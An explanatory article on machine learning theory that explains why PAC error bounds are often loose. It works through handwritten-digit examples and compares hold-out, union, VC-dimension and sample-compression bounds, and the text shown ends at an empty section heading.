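# Why PAC Error Bounds Are Loose in Practice

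## What a PAC bound promises

A probably approximately correct (PAC) bound is a theorem in learning theory that puts an upper limit on how often a trained classifier will be wrong on new data. Its only assumption about the data is that the training data and the new data come from the same source. This generality makes PAC bounds attractive, and mathematicians have proved them for many learning methods. On real data sets, however, the limit is often far above the measured error rate, and sometimes it is above 100% and so rules out nothing.

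### Reading handwritten digits

The basic terms are easiest to learn from an example, such as a program that reads handwritten digits off envelopes. USPS, a widely used collection of such digits from the US Postal Service, contains 9,298 images. *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) describes the usual split into 7,291 images for training and 2,007 for testing. Each image is a grid of 16 × 16 pixels in 31 shades of grey.

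An *example* is one image and its label, the digit it represents. There are 31^256 × 10 possible examples, a number 383 digits long, so the training set contains only a tiny fraction of them. Even so, Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2005), in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, noted that people in the field sometimes regarded USPS as a toy problem.

Learning theorists model the stream of mail as a *distribution*, which gives every possible example a fixed but unknown probability. The standard assumption is that every example, in training and afterwards, is drawn independently from the same distribution. Such examples are called IID, short for independent and identically distributed.

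A *classifier* is a rule that assigns a label to each input, here a digit to each image. A learning method uses the training examples to pick one classifier from a set of candidates, the *hypothesis class*. One such class contains all the rules that multiply each of the 256 pixel values by some weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off. Each of these rules can only answer yes or no, so a common way to read all ten digits is to train one rule per digit ("is it a 7 or not?") and combine the answers.

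The *training error* is the share of the training examples that the classifier gets wrong. The *true error* is the probability that it gets a new example from the same distribution wrong. The two can differ a lot. For example, a rule that gives a new image the label of the most similar training image has a training error of zero unless identical training images carry different labels, because every training image is most similar to itself. On the test digits, Proedrou, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2002), in *Transductive Confidence Machines for Pattern Recognition*, measured an error of 4.29% for a nearest-neighbour rule, which is 86 mistakes in 2,007. This figure is an estimate of the true error, because calculating the exact value would require knowing the distribution.

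### The guarantee and its two probabilities

A PAC bound connects what one can observe, the training data, with what one cannot, the true error. In its plainest form it is a statement about a learning method and a number of examples m:

Pr over training sets of size m [ true error of the resulting classifier ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

and it holds for every distribution from which the examples might come. The "approximately correct" part is ε, the limit on the error. The "probably" part is 1 − δ, the confidence that the limit holds.

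A PAC bound involves two probabilities. The inner one is the true error of the trained classifier, which is the probability that it misreads a new example, or the share of future mail it would misread. The outer one is taken over training sets. Suppose a thousand sorting offices each collect their own 7,291 digits from the same stream of mail and train by the same method, and a PAC bound holds with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. On average, at most ten offices will draw an unlucky sample and end up with a classifier that misreads more than 5% of the mail. An office cannot tell from the theorem whether it is one of them. Neither 5% nor 1% is the chance that the program has misread a particular envelope.

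A theorist uses a PAC bound to find how many examples are enough for a chosen ε and δ. Someone with a finished classifier already has m examples, chooses δ, and uses the bound to find the smallest ε it guarantees. Most of the disappointment with PAC bounds concerns this second use. The choice of δ is rarely the cause, because δ usually enters the bound through its logarithm, so greater confidence requires few extra examples. Halving ε, however, takes at least about twice as much data, and in many bounds four times as much.

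In many bounds, ε depends on the training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, *every* classifier in the hypothesis class has a true error no larger than its training error plus a penalty. The penalty shrinks as the training set grows, and it is larger for richer classes. The bound has to cover every classifier because the learning method chooses one only after it has the data.

### How well can any rule do?

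The strength of a guarantee depends on what the hypothesis class contains. For example, in a crude class for telling 0s from 1s, each classifier counts the inked pixels in an image and labels it a 1 if the count is below some cut-off k, and a 0 otherwise. If some cut-off separates every 0 from every 1 in the mail, the problem is *realizable*, meaning that some classifier in the class makes no errors. It is not realizable if even one faint 0 has fewer inked pixels than a thick 1. With an *agnostic* guarantee, which does not assume realizability, the trained classifier is guaranteed only to be nearly as good as the best one in the class, which may itself be poor.

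A richer class helps only up to a point, because some handwritten digits are ambiguous. Half the people who write a particular squiggle may mean a 4 and the other half a 9. If 2% of all images were evenly split like this, no classifier could have a true error below 1%. The lowest error any classifier could reach on a given distribution is the *Bayes error*.

Counting the members of a class doesn't work as a measure of its richness when there are infinitely many. The usual substitute for classes of yes-or-no rules is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The ink-counting class has a VC dimension of 1, because some cut-off can make any single image a 0 or a 1, but no cut-off calls the lighter of two images a 0 and the heavier one a 1. The weighted-sum rules described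 earlier have a VC dimension of 257, one more than the number of pixels. Roughly speaking, if a class can fit any labels on a set of 257 images, fitting them gives no evidence of how well a rule will do on new images, and a bound has to allow for that.

A bound is *vacuous* if it is no better than what guessing guarantees. Any bound above 1 is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. When classifying images of digits into ten classes, guessing at random is wrong 90% of the time, so a bound of 0.93 is also vacuous.

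### A theory of what is learnable

Vapnik and Chervonenkis discovered the VC dimension in the late 1960s. According to Vovk and colleagues, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant later rediscovered part of their theory independently, starting from a different question.

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) set out to make the notion of learning precise and to show what machines can and cannot learn, as computability theory had done for mechanical calculation. Valiant counted a machine as having learned a concept if it had acquired a program for recognising it by any means other than explicit programming. The concepts were logical formulas over yes-or-no variables, and a class of them was learnable if some procedure met two conditions. It had to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. It also had to return,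 with probability at least 1 − 1/h, a formula that never answers yes wrongly and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases. The number h set both the error and the probability of failure, though Valiant remarked that two separate parameters, today's ε and δ, would be more precise.

The distribution was to be "determined arbitrarily by nature", and the definition covers every possible distribution. Since a formula from the class generates the labels, the setting is realizable.

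Valiant proved that three families of formulas are learnable. One consists of formulas that join any number of conditions with "and", where each condition offers only a few alternatives. He also argued that if good ciphers exist, some easily computed functions cannot be learned efficiently. A good cipher is easy to compute with the key, but an attacker who sees a great many messages and their encryptions still cannot approximate it.

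A small calculation from the same paper shows how little the exact numbers matter for this purpose. An urn contains a vast number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws, with h = 100, are enough to be 99% sure that the types missing from the sample make up less than 1% of the urn. For ten types, that comes to 2,921 draws, whatever the proportions.

If the ten types are equally common, 66 draws are enough, because the chance of missing at least one type is at most 10 × 0.9^66, a little under 1%. Some of the gap comes from not knowing the proportions. Some comes from loose algebra, since the formula is an upper limit on a quantity that is itself somewhat under 1,900. The gap doesn't matter for a theory of learnability, which only requires that the number of draws grow in step with S and h, but it would matter to someone who had to pay for each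 marble.

Later work addressed the same sort of question. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, a class is learnable from some finite number of examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. This result determines which classes are learnable, whether the number of examples needed is a thousand or a billion. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* lists the theory's typical questions: whether a learner is sure to converge on the correct hypothesis, how many examples it needs, and how much computation it needs. These questions concern learning methods in general. Certifying one trained digit reader from one set of 7,291 images is a different task, in which a factor of forty decides whether the theorem is useful.

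### The complaint

The best-known criticism of PAC bounds as too loose is in the introduction to the 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues. They argue that the theory had not given good answers to how probably and how approximately a "probably approximately correct" prediction rule is correct. In digit recognition, one might want the probability of error to be below 0.05. But for training sets of realistic size, they found the available bounds "usually too loose to tell us anything interesting". Even on relatively clean data such as USPS, the typical bound on the probability of error was greater than 1. Bounds below 1 were usually available only for very simple problems or very large data sets. They make the same criticism of newer bounds, which depend on the training data and so should be tighter on easy problems.

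The introduction gives no calculation, but an earlier paper from the same circle, by Proedrou and colleagues, does. They applied a theorem they considered one of the tightest in PAC theory to a support vector machine, a method that separates two kinds of example by as wide a gap as possible. With ten yes-or-no classifiers, one for each digit, the theorem's limit on the total error was 1.7. They credit the example to Nouretdinov, Vovk and colleagues (2001), in *Pattern Recognition and Density Estimation Under the General I.i.d. Assumption*. In Proedrou and colleagues' own tests, a support vector machine misclassified 4.04% of the digits, so the limit was about forty times the observed error.

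They also objected that when learning algorithms of the time gave any measure of confidence, it often could not be applied to individual test examples. Tightening the bound would not fix this. Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders (1999), in *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness*, had already objected that machine learning methods output "bare predictions", and had illustrated the problem with an image halfway between a 2 and a 7. Someone who saw that image would trust the program less than usual, but a bound on the true error is the same for every image.

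These papers come from one group, centred on Royal Holloway in London, that invented a rival method now known as conformal prediction, which attaches a confidence value to each prediction. The group was promoting this method, so it had good reason to show PAC bounds at their worst. But anyone can repeat the calculation, so it does not depend on the group's motives. The same book also gives a favourable account of the oldest alternative, which is to keep some examples out of training and count the mistakes on them.

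Part of a PAC bound's looseness comes from allowing the classifier to be chosen after seeing the data. This part is the *selection cost*, and it doesn't arise for a classifier fixed before anyone looks at the test examples. Another part comes from constants, which are large in some theorems and never stated in others. The bound must also hold for every distribution, including ones much harder than the mail. Even a tight bound would cover only average error, so it wouldn't show whether a particular smudged envelope will be misread. The calculation also assumes clean data drawn independently from a single source, but real collections contain wrong labels, and the mail changes over time.

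## The tightest simple case: testing on held-out data

One can avoid the selection penalty by training a classifier on one set of examples, fixing it, and then counting its mistakes on a second set not used in training. An error limit computed from that count is a *hold-out bound*. It is the simplest PAC bound and, for a given number of test examples, about as tight as any bound can be, so it is a useful baseline for judging the others.

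The support vector machine that misread 4.04% of the USPS test digits made 81 mistakes in 2,007. Suppose its true error is p. Each test digit then works like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "mistake" with probability p, and the tosses are independent because the digits are. The number of mistakes K in n tosses therefore follows the binomial distribution:

Pr[K ≤ k] = sum over j = 0, …, k of (n choose j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j).

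Nothing else about the classifier enters the formula, including how many weights it has, whether 257 or a billion, and how well it was trained. The formula holds as long as the classifier was fixed beforehand and the test digits are independent draws from the same source as future mail. The remaining step is to work backwards from the observed K to the unknown p.

### Hoeffding's inequality

The quick way uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For any gap t > 0,

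Pr[K/n ≤ p − t] ≤ e^(−2nt²).

For any positive number λ, the test error falls short of p by at least t exactly when e^(λ(np − K − nt)) is at least 1. The probability that a positive quantity is at least 1 is no greater than its average. Because the tosses are independent, the average here is a product of n factors, one per toss, each at most e^(λ²/8 − λt). Setting λ = 4t minimizes the resulting bound, so the probability is at most e^(−2nt²).

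Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ K/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For 81 mistakes on 2,007 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 4.04% + 2.73%, or about 6.8%. Proedrou and colleagues got 170% when they applied the training-data theorem to the same kind of classifier on the same collection.

The 6.8% is still looser than it needs to be, because the factor λ²/8 has to cover every coin, including a fair one, whose results vary the most. A classifier that errs 4% of the time has a variance of about 0.04 per toss, against 0.25 for a fair coin. Langford points out in his doctoral thesis, *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*, that machine learning aims for error rates far from 50%, where Hoeffding's inequality becomes loose.

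### Inverting the binomial exactly

A computer can find the error limit without the inequality. For each candidate value of p, it calculates the probability that a classifier with true error p makes 81 or fewer mistakes. This probability is about 17% for p = 4.5% and about 2% for p = 5%. The error limit is the largest p for which the probability is at least δ. For δ = 5%, the limit is 4.8%. If the true error were higher than that, the probability of so few mistakes would be below 5%, so the method gives too low a limit for at most 5% of test sets. Clopper and Pearson used this idea for confidence intervals in 1934.

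Between the two methods lies the relative-entropy form of the Chernoff bound. It limits p through

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, where q = K/n,

and for the digits it gives 5.2%. Most of Hoeffding's slack thus comes from treating a good classifier as if it were a fair coin. The rest comes from replacing the binomial sum with an exponential.

The difference between the methods grows as classifiers improve. If the support vector machine had made no mistakes on the 2,007 digits, Hoeffding's limit would be 2.7% and the exact limit 0.15%, about one-eighteenth as large. When a classifier makes no mistakes, the exact limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while Hoeffding's shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

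In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) urged researchers to report the exact limit instead of the usual "error plus or minus two standard deviations". That rule approximates the number of mistakes with a bell curve, which fails when errors are rare. It can produce an error rate of 1% ± 2%, a range that includes negative values, and after a perfect test score it gives an interval of zero width, however small the test set.

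The 4.8% upper limit has very little slack. The same method gives a lower limit of 3.3%, and the gap between the two reflects random variation in which 2,007 digits were sampled. Halving the gap would take about four times as many test digits. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% increases the upper limit only to 5.6%.

### Hold-out bounds against training-data bounds

Langford (2002), in *Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds*, measured how much worse training-data bounds are than the hold-out bound on 13 data sets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). The classifiers were decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions about it. For the hold-out bound, Langford trained a tree on 80% of the examples and tested it on the other 20%. The training-data bounds could use every example.

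Three bounds used the training data. The crudest counts all the trees the method could have produced. The "microchoice" bound counts only the alternatives the algorithm faced while building its tree, and the "shell" bound also takes into account how errors are spread over all the trees. The table gives the resulting limits on true error, at 90% confidence, for seven of the data sets.

| Data set | Examples | Counting all trees | Microchoice | Shell | Hold-out |
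|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle landings | 15 | 100% | 90.8% | 80.5% | 96.5% |
| Post-operative patients | 90 | 100% | 49.8% | 47.5% | 67.1% |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 100% | 18.0% | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 92.6% | 30.3% | 26.9% | 14.1% |
| Chess endgames | 3,196 | 100% | 17.1% | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 100% | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.14% |
| Nursery applications | 12,960 | 91% | 18.1% | 9.3% | 1.3% |

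Langford concluded that training-data bounds were better below 100 examples, that hold-out bounds were generally better between 100 and 1,000, and that hold-out bounds were clearly and consistently better above 1,000. The advantage of training-data bounds on tiny data sets means little. The shuttle data leave only three examples for testing, and the hold-out limit of 96.5% is what two mistakes out of three would give. The shell bound's limit of 80.5% is lower, but still worse than tossing a coin. The shell bound seems to do well on 32 lung cancer cases, with a limit of 5.1%, but that figure is probably a misprint, because even a classifier fixed in advance that got all 32 right would have a limit of about 7%.

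The mushroom data are at the opposite extreme. A perfect score on about 1,600 test mushrooms gives a hold-out bound of 0.14%. Even the best training-data bound is eleven times higher.

Langford also proved that the two kinds of bound can be combined, so that a classifier's limit rises much only if it looks bad on both counts, weighed together. Combining the hold-out and microchoice bounds lowered the limit for the post-operative patients from 67.1% to 44.6%. It left the mushroom result unchanged and made a few others slightly worse, such as the voting limit, which rose from 6.0% to 7.2%.

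The 2005 tutorial repeated the comparison with support vector machines on eight UCI problems, with 145 to 1,428 examples each. Langford held out 30% of the data and computed the bounds at 99% confidence. He compared the hold-out bound with a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a randomised version of the classifier. The PAC-Bayes bound was tight enough to be informative, which was unusual for bounds of its type, but it was not competitive with the hold-out bound, even when computed from all the data.

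### The price of withheld examples

The USPS test digits make up more than a fifth of the collection, and a classifier trained on all 9,298 images would probably be a little better. Holding out data reduces accuracy only slightly for most large data sets, but the reduction can be large when a learner improves suddenly at a certain number of examples. Suppose there are 100 switches, and a label records whether an odd number of the switches in some unknown subset are on. With slightly more than 100 random examples, the learner can use algebra to find the subset. With 80, it can only guess, so holding out 20% of the data could leave it with a useless classifier instead of a perfect one.

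Holding out fewer examples loosens the limit. If the test set had contained only 200 digits and the classifier had misclassified 8, its test error would have been about the same, 4%, but the exact limit would have been about 7%.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use the same examples for both training and testing. Cross-validation divides the data into K parts and uses each part in turn to test a classifier trained on the others. It is widely used, but its general guarantees are weak. Although cross-validation tests on all m examples, the guarantee given in *Quantitative Prediction Bounds*, Langford's page of research results, is only that it is at least as good as a single hold-out set of m/K examples.

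Progressive validation has a stronger guarantee. On the USPS digits, it would train on the 7,291 training images, test on the first test digit, add that digit to the training set, retrain, test on the second digit, and so on. This would produce 2,007 classifiers, trained on 8,294 digits on average, and the method would pick one at random to classify each new image. Langford's thesis proves that Hoeffding's bound still holds for the average error of this random mixture. The classifier changes from one test to the next, but each is fixed before it is tested, and its test digit is not in its training set. The drawbacks are that the method requires repeated training and that the guarantee covers the mixture, not the last classifier, which is probably the best.

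Unlabelled data can help with this last problem. Kääriäinen (2005), in *Generalization Error Bounds Using Unlabeled Data*, turned bounds for randomised classifiers into bounds for a single classifier trained on all the labelled examples. The single classifier's error is at most the randomised classifier's error plus the rate at which the two disagree, and unlabelled images are enough to measure that rate. Kääriäinen tried this on support vector machines for MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, and judged that the bounds might be tight enough for practical use.

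### Thirty examples

The case for using every example in training is strongest when there are very few of them. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) tested how tight each kind of bound could be, at best, with about 30 to 60 examples. They generated artificial problems with points on a line as inputs and yes or no as labels. They trained neural networks on 80,000 of these problems to act as learning methods, each tuned to make one particular bound as low as possible, and compared the results on 1,024 new problems at 90% confidence.

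The PAC-Bayes bounds, which let a learner train on all the examples, matched or slightly beat the Chernoff form of the hold-out bound, but the exact binomial hold-out bound beat them all. It did best when the learner trained on 40% of the examples and tested on the rest, or 12 and 18 out of 30. The choice of formula matters at this size, since two mistakes on 18 test examples give an exact limit of 27% but a Chernoff limit of 33%. Foong and colleagues also proved that when the learner has learned nothing from the data, the general theorem behind most PAC-Bayes bounds can at best match the Chernoff form, so those bounds start out looser than the exact calculation.

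However, the classifiers with the best guarantee had roughly double the true error of those trained for the PAC-Bayes bounds with the same 40% split. Someone with 30 examples may therefore have to choose between a more accurate classifier and a tighter guarantee. These are one-dimensional toy problems, with learners tuned to them in a way that is impossible for a real data set, so the experiment shows how tight the bounds can be in principle but does not predict how they would do on, say, 30 medical records.

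### Using a test set more than once

A hold-out bound is easy to misread even when the test set is used properly. If a classifier makes 81 mistakes and the 95% bound gives a limit of 4.8%, that does not mean the true error has a 95% probability of being below 4.8%. In a discussion of *The State of Tight Bounds*, a post on Langford's blog, the statistician Radford Neal objected that a bound which fails for at most 5% of samples may fail far more often among the samples that gave one particular result. For example, a classifier with a true error of 5% will make 81 mistakes or fewer on about 2% of test sets, and the limit, which is then 4.8% or less, will be wrong on all of them. Langford agreed, and added that hold-out bounds are open to the same misreading.

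Choosing a classifier by its test score makes its error limit less reliable. Suppose a team tests twenty classifiers, each with a true error of 5%, on the same 2,007 digits and reports the one with the fewest mistakes. Each classifier has about a 5% chance of getting a limit below its true error. If their mistakes were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one limit was too low, and the team would report one of those classifiers. Classifiers trained on the same images tend to misclassify the same digits, so the actual chance would be lower, but it could still be well above the advertised 5%.

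The cleanest remedy is to choose with one held-out set and save another for a single final test of the winner. Giving each of k classifiers its own test set would take k times as many examples and would not help. Their mistakes would be unrelated, but the team would still report the luckiest one. The team can also keep one test set and divide δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, a winner that made 81 mistakes would get a limit of 5.7% instead of 4.8%. Dividing δ this way works only if the list of candidates is complete before testing starts. If each score influences what the team tries next, the team has to count every classifier it might have tried, including those it didn't.

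### Why a good test is not enough

A test set is usually the best tool for finding out whether a digit reader works. *The State of Tight Bounds* says one might also want a bound to give insight into what makes learning succeed and ideas for better algorithms. Hold-out bounds offer little of either, because they are calculated only from the number of mistakes and the number of test examples. If one method finds a real pattern in the digits and another uses some peculiar shortcut, but both get 81 test digits wrong, they receive the same 4.8% bound.

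A bound computed from training data also has to account for how the learner arrived at its classifier. Such a bound can show when a low training error is good evidence of a low true error, which most learning methods assume when they choose a classifier because it fits the training data. A learner can also choose the classifier with the lowest bound, but this is a good idea only if the bound rises and falls with the true error. A commenter on Langford's post gave a counterexample in which a classifier has a parameter θ and its probability of error is bounded by 1 + θ². This bound always holds and is lowest at θ = 0, but that is no reason to set θ to zero. Langford replied that the better training-data bounds never exceed 1, but acknowledged that researchers did not yet fully understand which bounds are sensible to minimise.

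## The price of choosing among many classifiers

A perfect score on the training examples is weaker evidence than a perfect score on held-out ones, because the classifier was selected for scoring well on the training examples. Suppose a program generates a million yes-or-no rules, each of which labels every possible image by coin toss, and tests them all on 20 training images. Each rule has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right, so there is a roughly 60% chance that at least one does. Putting that rule's perfect score into the hold-out formula would give an upper limit of 14% on its error at 95% confidence, although its true error is 50%.

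The choice of rule depended on the images, and the hold-out formula does not account for the other 999,999 rules that might have done well on them by chance instead.

### The union bound

A team that tests 100 finished classifiers on one test set can account for choosing among them by dividing δ by 100. The same correction works for a learning method, but the candidates are now all the classifiers in the hypothesis class H. The simplest case is a finite class and a learner that returns a classifier with no errors on its n training examples.

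Take one classifier in H whose true error is above ε. It gets a single random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all n right with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The *union bound* is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Since H has at most |H| such classifiers,

Pr[ some classifier with true error above ε makes no training errors ] ≤ |H| · e^(−εn).

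Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H that makes no training errors has

true error ≤ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

Because the statement covers all of H at once, it holds however the learner made its choice.

Enlarging the class raises the error limit slowly, because the limit grows with only the logarithm of |H|. With 7,291 examples and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.04% for a single classifier chosen in advance and 0.23% for the best of a million. But realistic classes contain far more than a million classifiers. If a computer stores the 256 weights and the cut-off of a weighted-sum rule in 8 bits each, there are 2^2056 possible rules and the limit is about 20%. If it stores them in 32 bits each, the limit is 78%, although the extra precision hardly changes any rule's answers.

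For a classifier that makes training errors, one inverts the binomial as for a test set, with δ/|H| in place of δ. Classifiers that seem more plausible can get larger shares of δ, as long as the shares add up to δ and are set before seeing the data. Langford gives the example of a rule that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If those were test days, the exact upper bound on its error rate at 90% confidence is 47%. If they were training days and the rule had been given a tenth of δ beforehand, the bound rises to 51%.

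### Classifiers that fail together

The union bound adds up probabilities as if no two classifiers ever had misleadingly low error on the same sample. This is nearly true in a learning problem Langford constructed, where each classifier uses a different yes-or-no feature of the input and the features' errors are independent. There the bound fails with probability at least δ − δ², or 4.75% when δ is 5%, so nobody can improve it much without using some further fact about the classifiers or the data.

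At the other extreme, H might contain a million copies of one classifier. If one copy has a misleadingly low training error, they all do, so the right limit is the hold-out limit, with no added term for choosing among them.

Real classes lie in between, and overlap can matter a lot, as it does for rules that tell 0s from 1s by counting inked pixels. These rules have 258 possible cut-offs. With 1,000 training images, a perfect training score and 95% confidence, the union bound limits the error to about 0.9%. But cut-offs of 100 and 101 disagree only on images with exactly 100 inked pixels, so if one does well on a sample, the other almost certainly will too.

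A more careful argument uses this overlap. Suppose some cut-off k* is always right. A cut-off that is too high misreads only images whose ink lies between k* and that cut-off. For its true error to exceed ε while its training error is zero, no training image can fall in a band of ink just above k* that has probability at least ε. That happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. The same is true of a band just below k* for cut-offs that are too low. These two events cover every case, so ln 2 replaces ln 258 and the limit falls to 0.37%, close to the 0.30% for a single classifier fixed in advance. The argument would also work if a scanner measured ink on a continuous scale and the class were infinite, where the plain union bound gives no limit at all.

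### Infinitely many classifiers

To handle infinite classes in general, Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the different ways the classifiers can label a given set of inputs, rather than the classifiers themselves. On m images with different amounts of ink, the infinitely many cut-offs produce only m + 1 different labellings. The *growth function* Π(m) is the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on any m inputs. It is at most 2^m, the number of possible yes-or-no labellings.

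The growth function reaches 2^m as long as m is no larger than the VC dimension, here written v. *Sauer's lemma*, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved, limits its growth from there on:

Π(m) ≤ (m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose v) ≤ (em/v)^v for m ≥ v ≥ 1.

*Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Floyd and Warmuth, 1995) gives the example of a class with a VC dimension of 2, which can label some pair of inputs in all 4 ways, but any three inputs in at most 7 of the 8 ways and any four in at most 11 of the 16. The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. For the weighted-sum rules, with v = 257, the lemma allows about 10^562 of the more than 10^4389 possible labellings of 14,582 images, regardless of the precision of the weights.

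However, Π(n) cannot directly replace |H| in the union bound. The union bound needs a list of candidates fixed before the data are seen, but the possible labellings depend on which images are in the sample. Two classifiers that agree on all n training images may also have very different true errors. The standard solution is to imagine a second, "ghost" sample of n more examples.

Suppose some classifier has a true error above ε but makes no errors on the real sample. Unless n is very small, it will make at least εn/2 errors on the ghost sample with probability at least one half. So the probability that such a classifier exists is at most twice the probability that some classifier makes no errors on the real sample and at least εn/2 on the ghost sample. This second event depends only on the 2n examples in the two samples. The class can label them in at most Π(2n) ways, so the union bound can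 now run over those labellings.

For each labelling, imagine dealing the pooled examples at random into a real half and a ghost half. If a labelling has k errors in the pool, all of them land in the ghost half with probability at most 2^(−k). Adding up gives

Pr[ some classifier with true error above ε makes no training errors ] ≤ 2 · Π(2n) · 2^(−εn/2).

The ghost sample therefore adds a factor of 2 in front, doubles the number of inputs in the growth function, and weakens the exponent. For one weighted-sum rule on the digits, the limit is about 51%, compared with 18% if Π(2n) could replace |H| in the formula for finite classes.

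### Rebuilding a classifier from a few examples

This method gives no useful bound for the support vector machine that classifies the USPS digits best. That machine weighs nearly three million products of three pixels, so its VC dimension is in the millions. With only 7,291 training examples, the growth function is 2^m, and Sauer's lemma can't improve on that. Yet the classifier depends on very little of its data. It is determined by the *support vectors*, which are the training examples nearest the border between the two classes and any on the wrong side of it. Training again without the other examples would produce the same classifier.

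Littlestone and Warmuth (1986), in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, turned this property into an error bound. Their motivating cases were geometric. For example, if a learner draws the smallest upright rectangle around all the positive points in a plane, at most four of those points determine its sides, however many there are. A *sample compression scheme* consists of one procedure that selects a small subset of the training examples and another that builds a classifier from that subset alone. The classifier must label the rest of the sample correctly.

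Let l be the number of training examples and d the number that the scheme keeps. The argument has four steps.

First, suppose we choose d positions in the sample before seeing any data, say the first d, and build a classifier from the examples in those positions. The other l − d examples had no influence on the classifier, so they are a proper test set. If the classifier's true error is above ε, it labels them all correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^(l − d).

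Second, allow for the fact that the learner chose the positions after seeing the data. There are (l choose d) possible sets of positions, and the union bound gives a failure probability below

(l choose d) · (1 − ε)^(l − d).

Littlestone and Warmuth proved this theorem. It does not involve VC dimension, and the classifier need not come from any particular class.

Third, the number of support vectors, d, is known only after training and could be anything up to l. Splitting δ equally among the possible sizes multiplies the bound on the failure probability by l.

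The last step is algebra. The number of subsets (l choose d) is at most (el/d)^d, by the same inequality as in Sauer's lemma, and (1 − ε)^(l − d) is at most e^(−ε(l − d)). Setting l · (el/d)^d · e^(−ε(l − d)) equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ (1 / (l − d)) · ( d ln(el/d) + ln(l/δ) ).

The number of subsets replaces the number of classifiers. Littlestone and Warmuth also let the scheme keep extra information, such as a note of which points belong to which of several rectangles. If the note can take Q values, the bound on the failure probability grows by a factor of Q. A scheme that keeps only a note and no examples is a finite class, so the formula reduces to the ordinary union bound.

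### The digit reader's bill

Proedrou and colleagues applied this formula to the USPS digits. The ten one-digit classifiers had an average of 274 support vectors among the 7,291 training digits. The table shows the parts of the resulting limit at 95% confidence. Each part is a logarithm divided by 7,017, the number of training digits that were not support vectors.

| What the term allows for | Term | Value | Adds to the error limit |
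|---|---|---|---|
| An unlucky sample, for a classifier fixed in advance | ln(1/δ) | 3.0 | 0.04% |
| Not knowing how many support vectors there will be | ln l | 8.9 | 0.13% |
| Not knowing which examples they will be | d ln(el/d) | 1,173 | 16.7% |
| Total | | 1,185 | 16.9% |

The first row is what a hold-out bound would give for a classifier fixed beforehand that read all 7,017 digits correctly. The third row is about 390 times as large. Proedrou and colleagues dropped the first two rows, which hardly matter, and rounded the third to 0.17. They then added up the limits for the ten classifiers and got 1.7, while the measured error was 4.04%.

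Little of this looseness comes from the algebra in the last step. Using the exact number of subsets and the exact power of 1 − ε lowers the limit for one classifier only from 16.9% to 15.4%. The main cause is the union bound, which adds up the chance of being misled by each of the more than 10^505 ways to pick 274 digits out of 7,291, as if these chances never overlapped. Many of them overlap almost completely, because swapping one support vector for a nearly identical digit would give nearly the same classifier. Most of the subsets would also never come out of training, because a support vector machine keeps digits near the border, not 274 clear, typical ones.

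Each support vector adds about 0.06 percentage points to the error bound, so a one-digit classifier could have only about 60 of them for the bound to fall to 5%. Anything that blurs the border between classes, including wrong labels, raises the bound by adding support vectors, since a mislabelled digit tends to become one.

Langford tried the compression bound on support vector machines for the eight UCI problems in his tutorial, and it did not work well there either. He also constructed a learning problem for which the bound is almost exact, but the construction again requires classifiers that make errors independently. The bound does better with learning algorithms designed to depend on very few examples, such as the set covering machine.

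### Adding up ten classifiers

Summing the ten limits is another use of the union bound. If all ten yes-or-no rules are right about an image, so is the combined reader, and the probability that at least one is wrong is no greater than the sum of their error rates. This step also loosens the bound, because when the reader mistakes a 4 for a 9, the rules for 4s and 9s have usually both failed, and the sum counts the image twice. The total of 1.7 is worse than that of ten rules that ignore the image and always answer "no". Their error rates would add up to exactly 1 (100%), since each image is one of the ten digits.

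Treating the reader as a single classifier avoids the summation. Together, the ten rules have at most 2,740 distinct support vectors, since some digits may serve several rules. Training all ten rules on these digits alone reproduces the whole reader. A training digit that a support vector machine misreads is always one of its support vectors, so the reader makes no errors on the remaining digits, which number at least 4,551.

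With the exact number of subsets and the exact power, the compression argument then bounds the reader's true error at 65%, which is no longer vacuous. The simplified formula still gives 119%, because its approximations become poor when the kept subset is a large part of the sample.

The most quoted number against PAC bounds, an error limit above 1 on clean digits, is partly due to how critics applied the theorem. The better calculation gives a limit of 65%, but that is still sixteen times the measured error and too loose to be useful in practice. The 2,007 test digits give a limit of 4.8%.

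### Fewer ways to be misled

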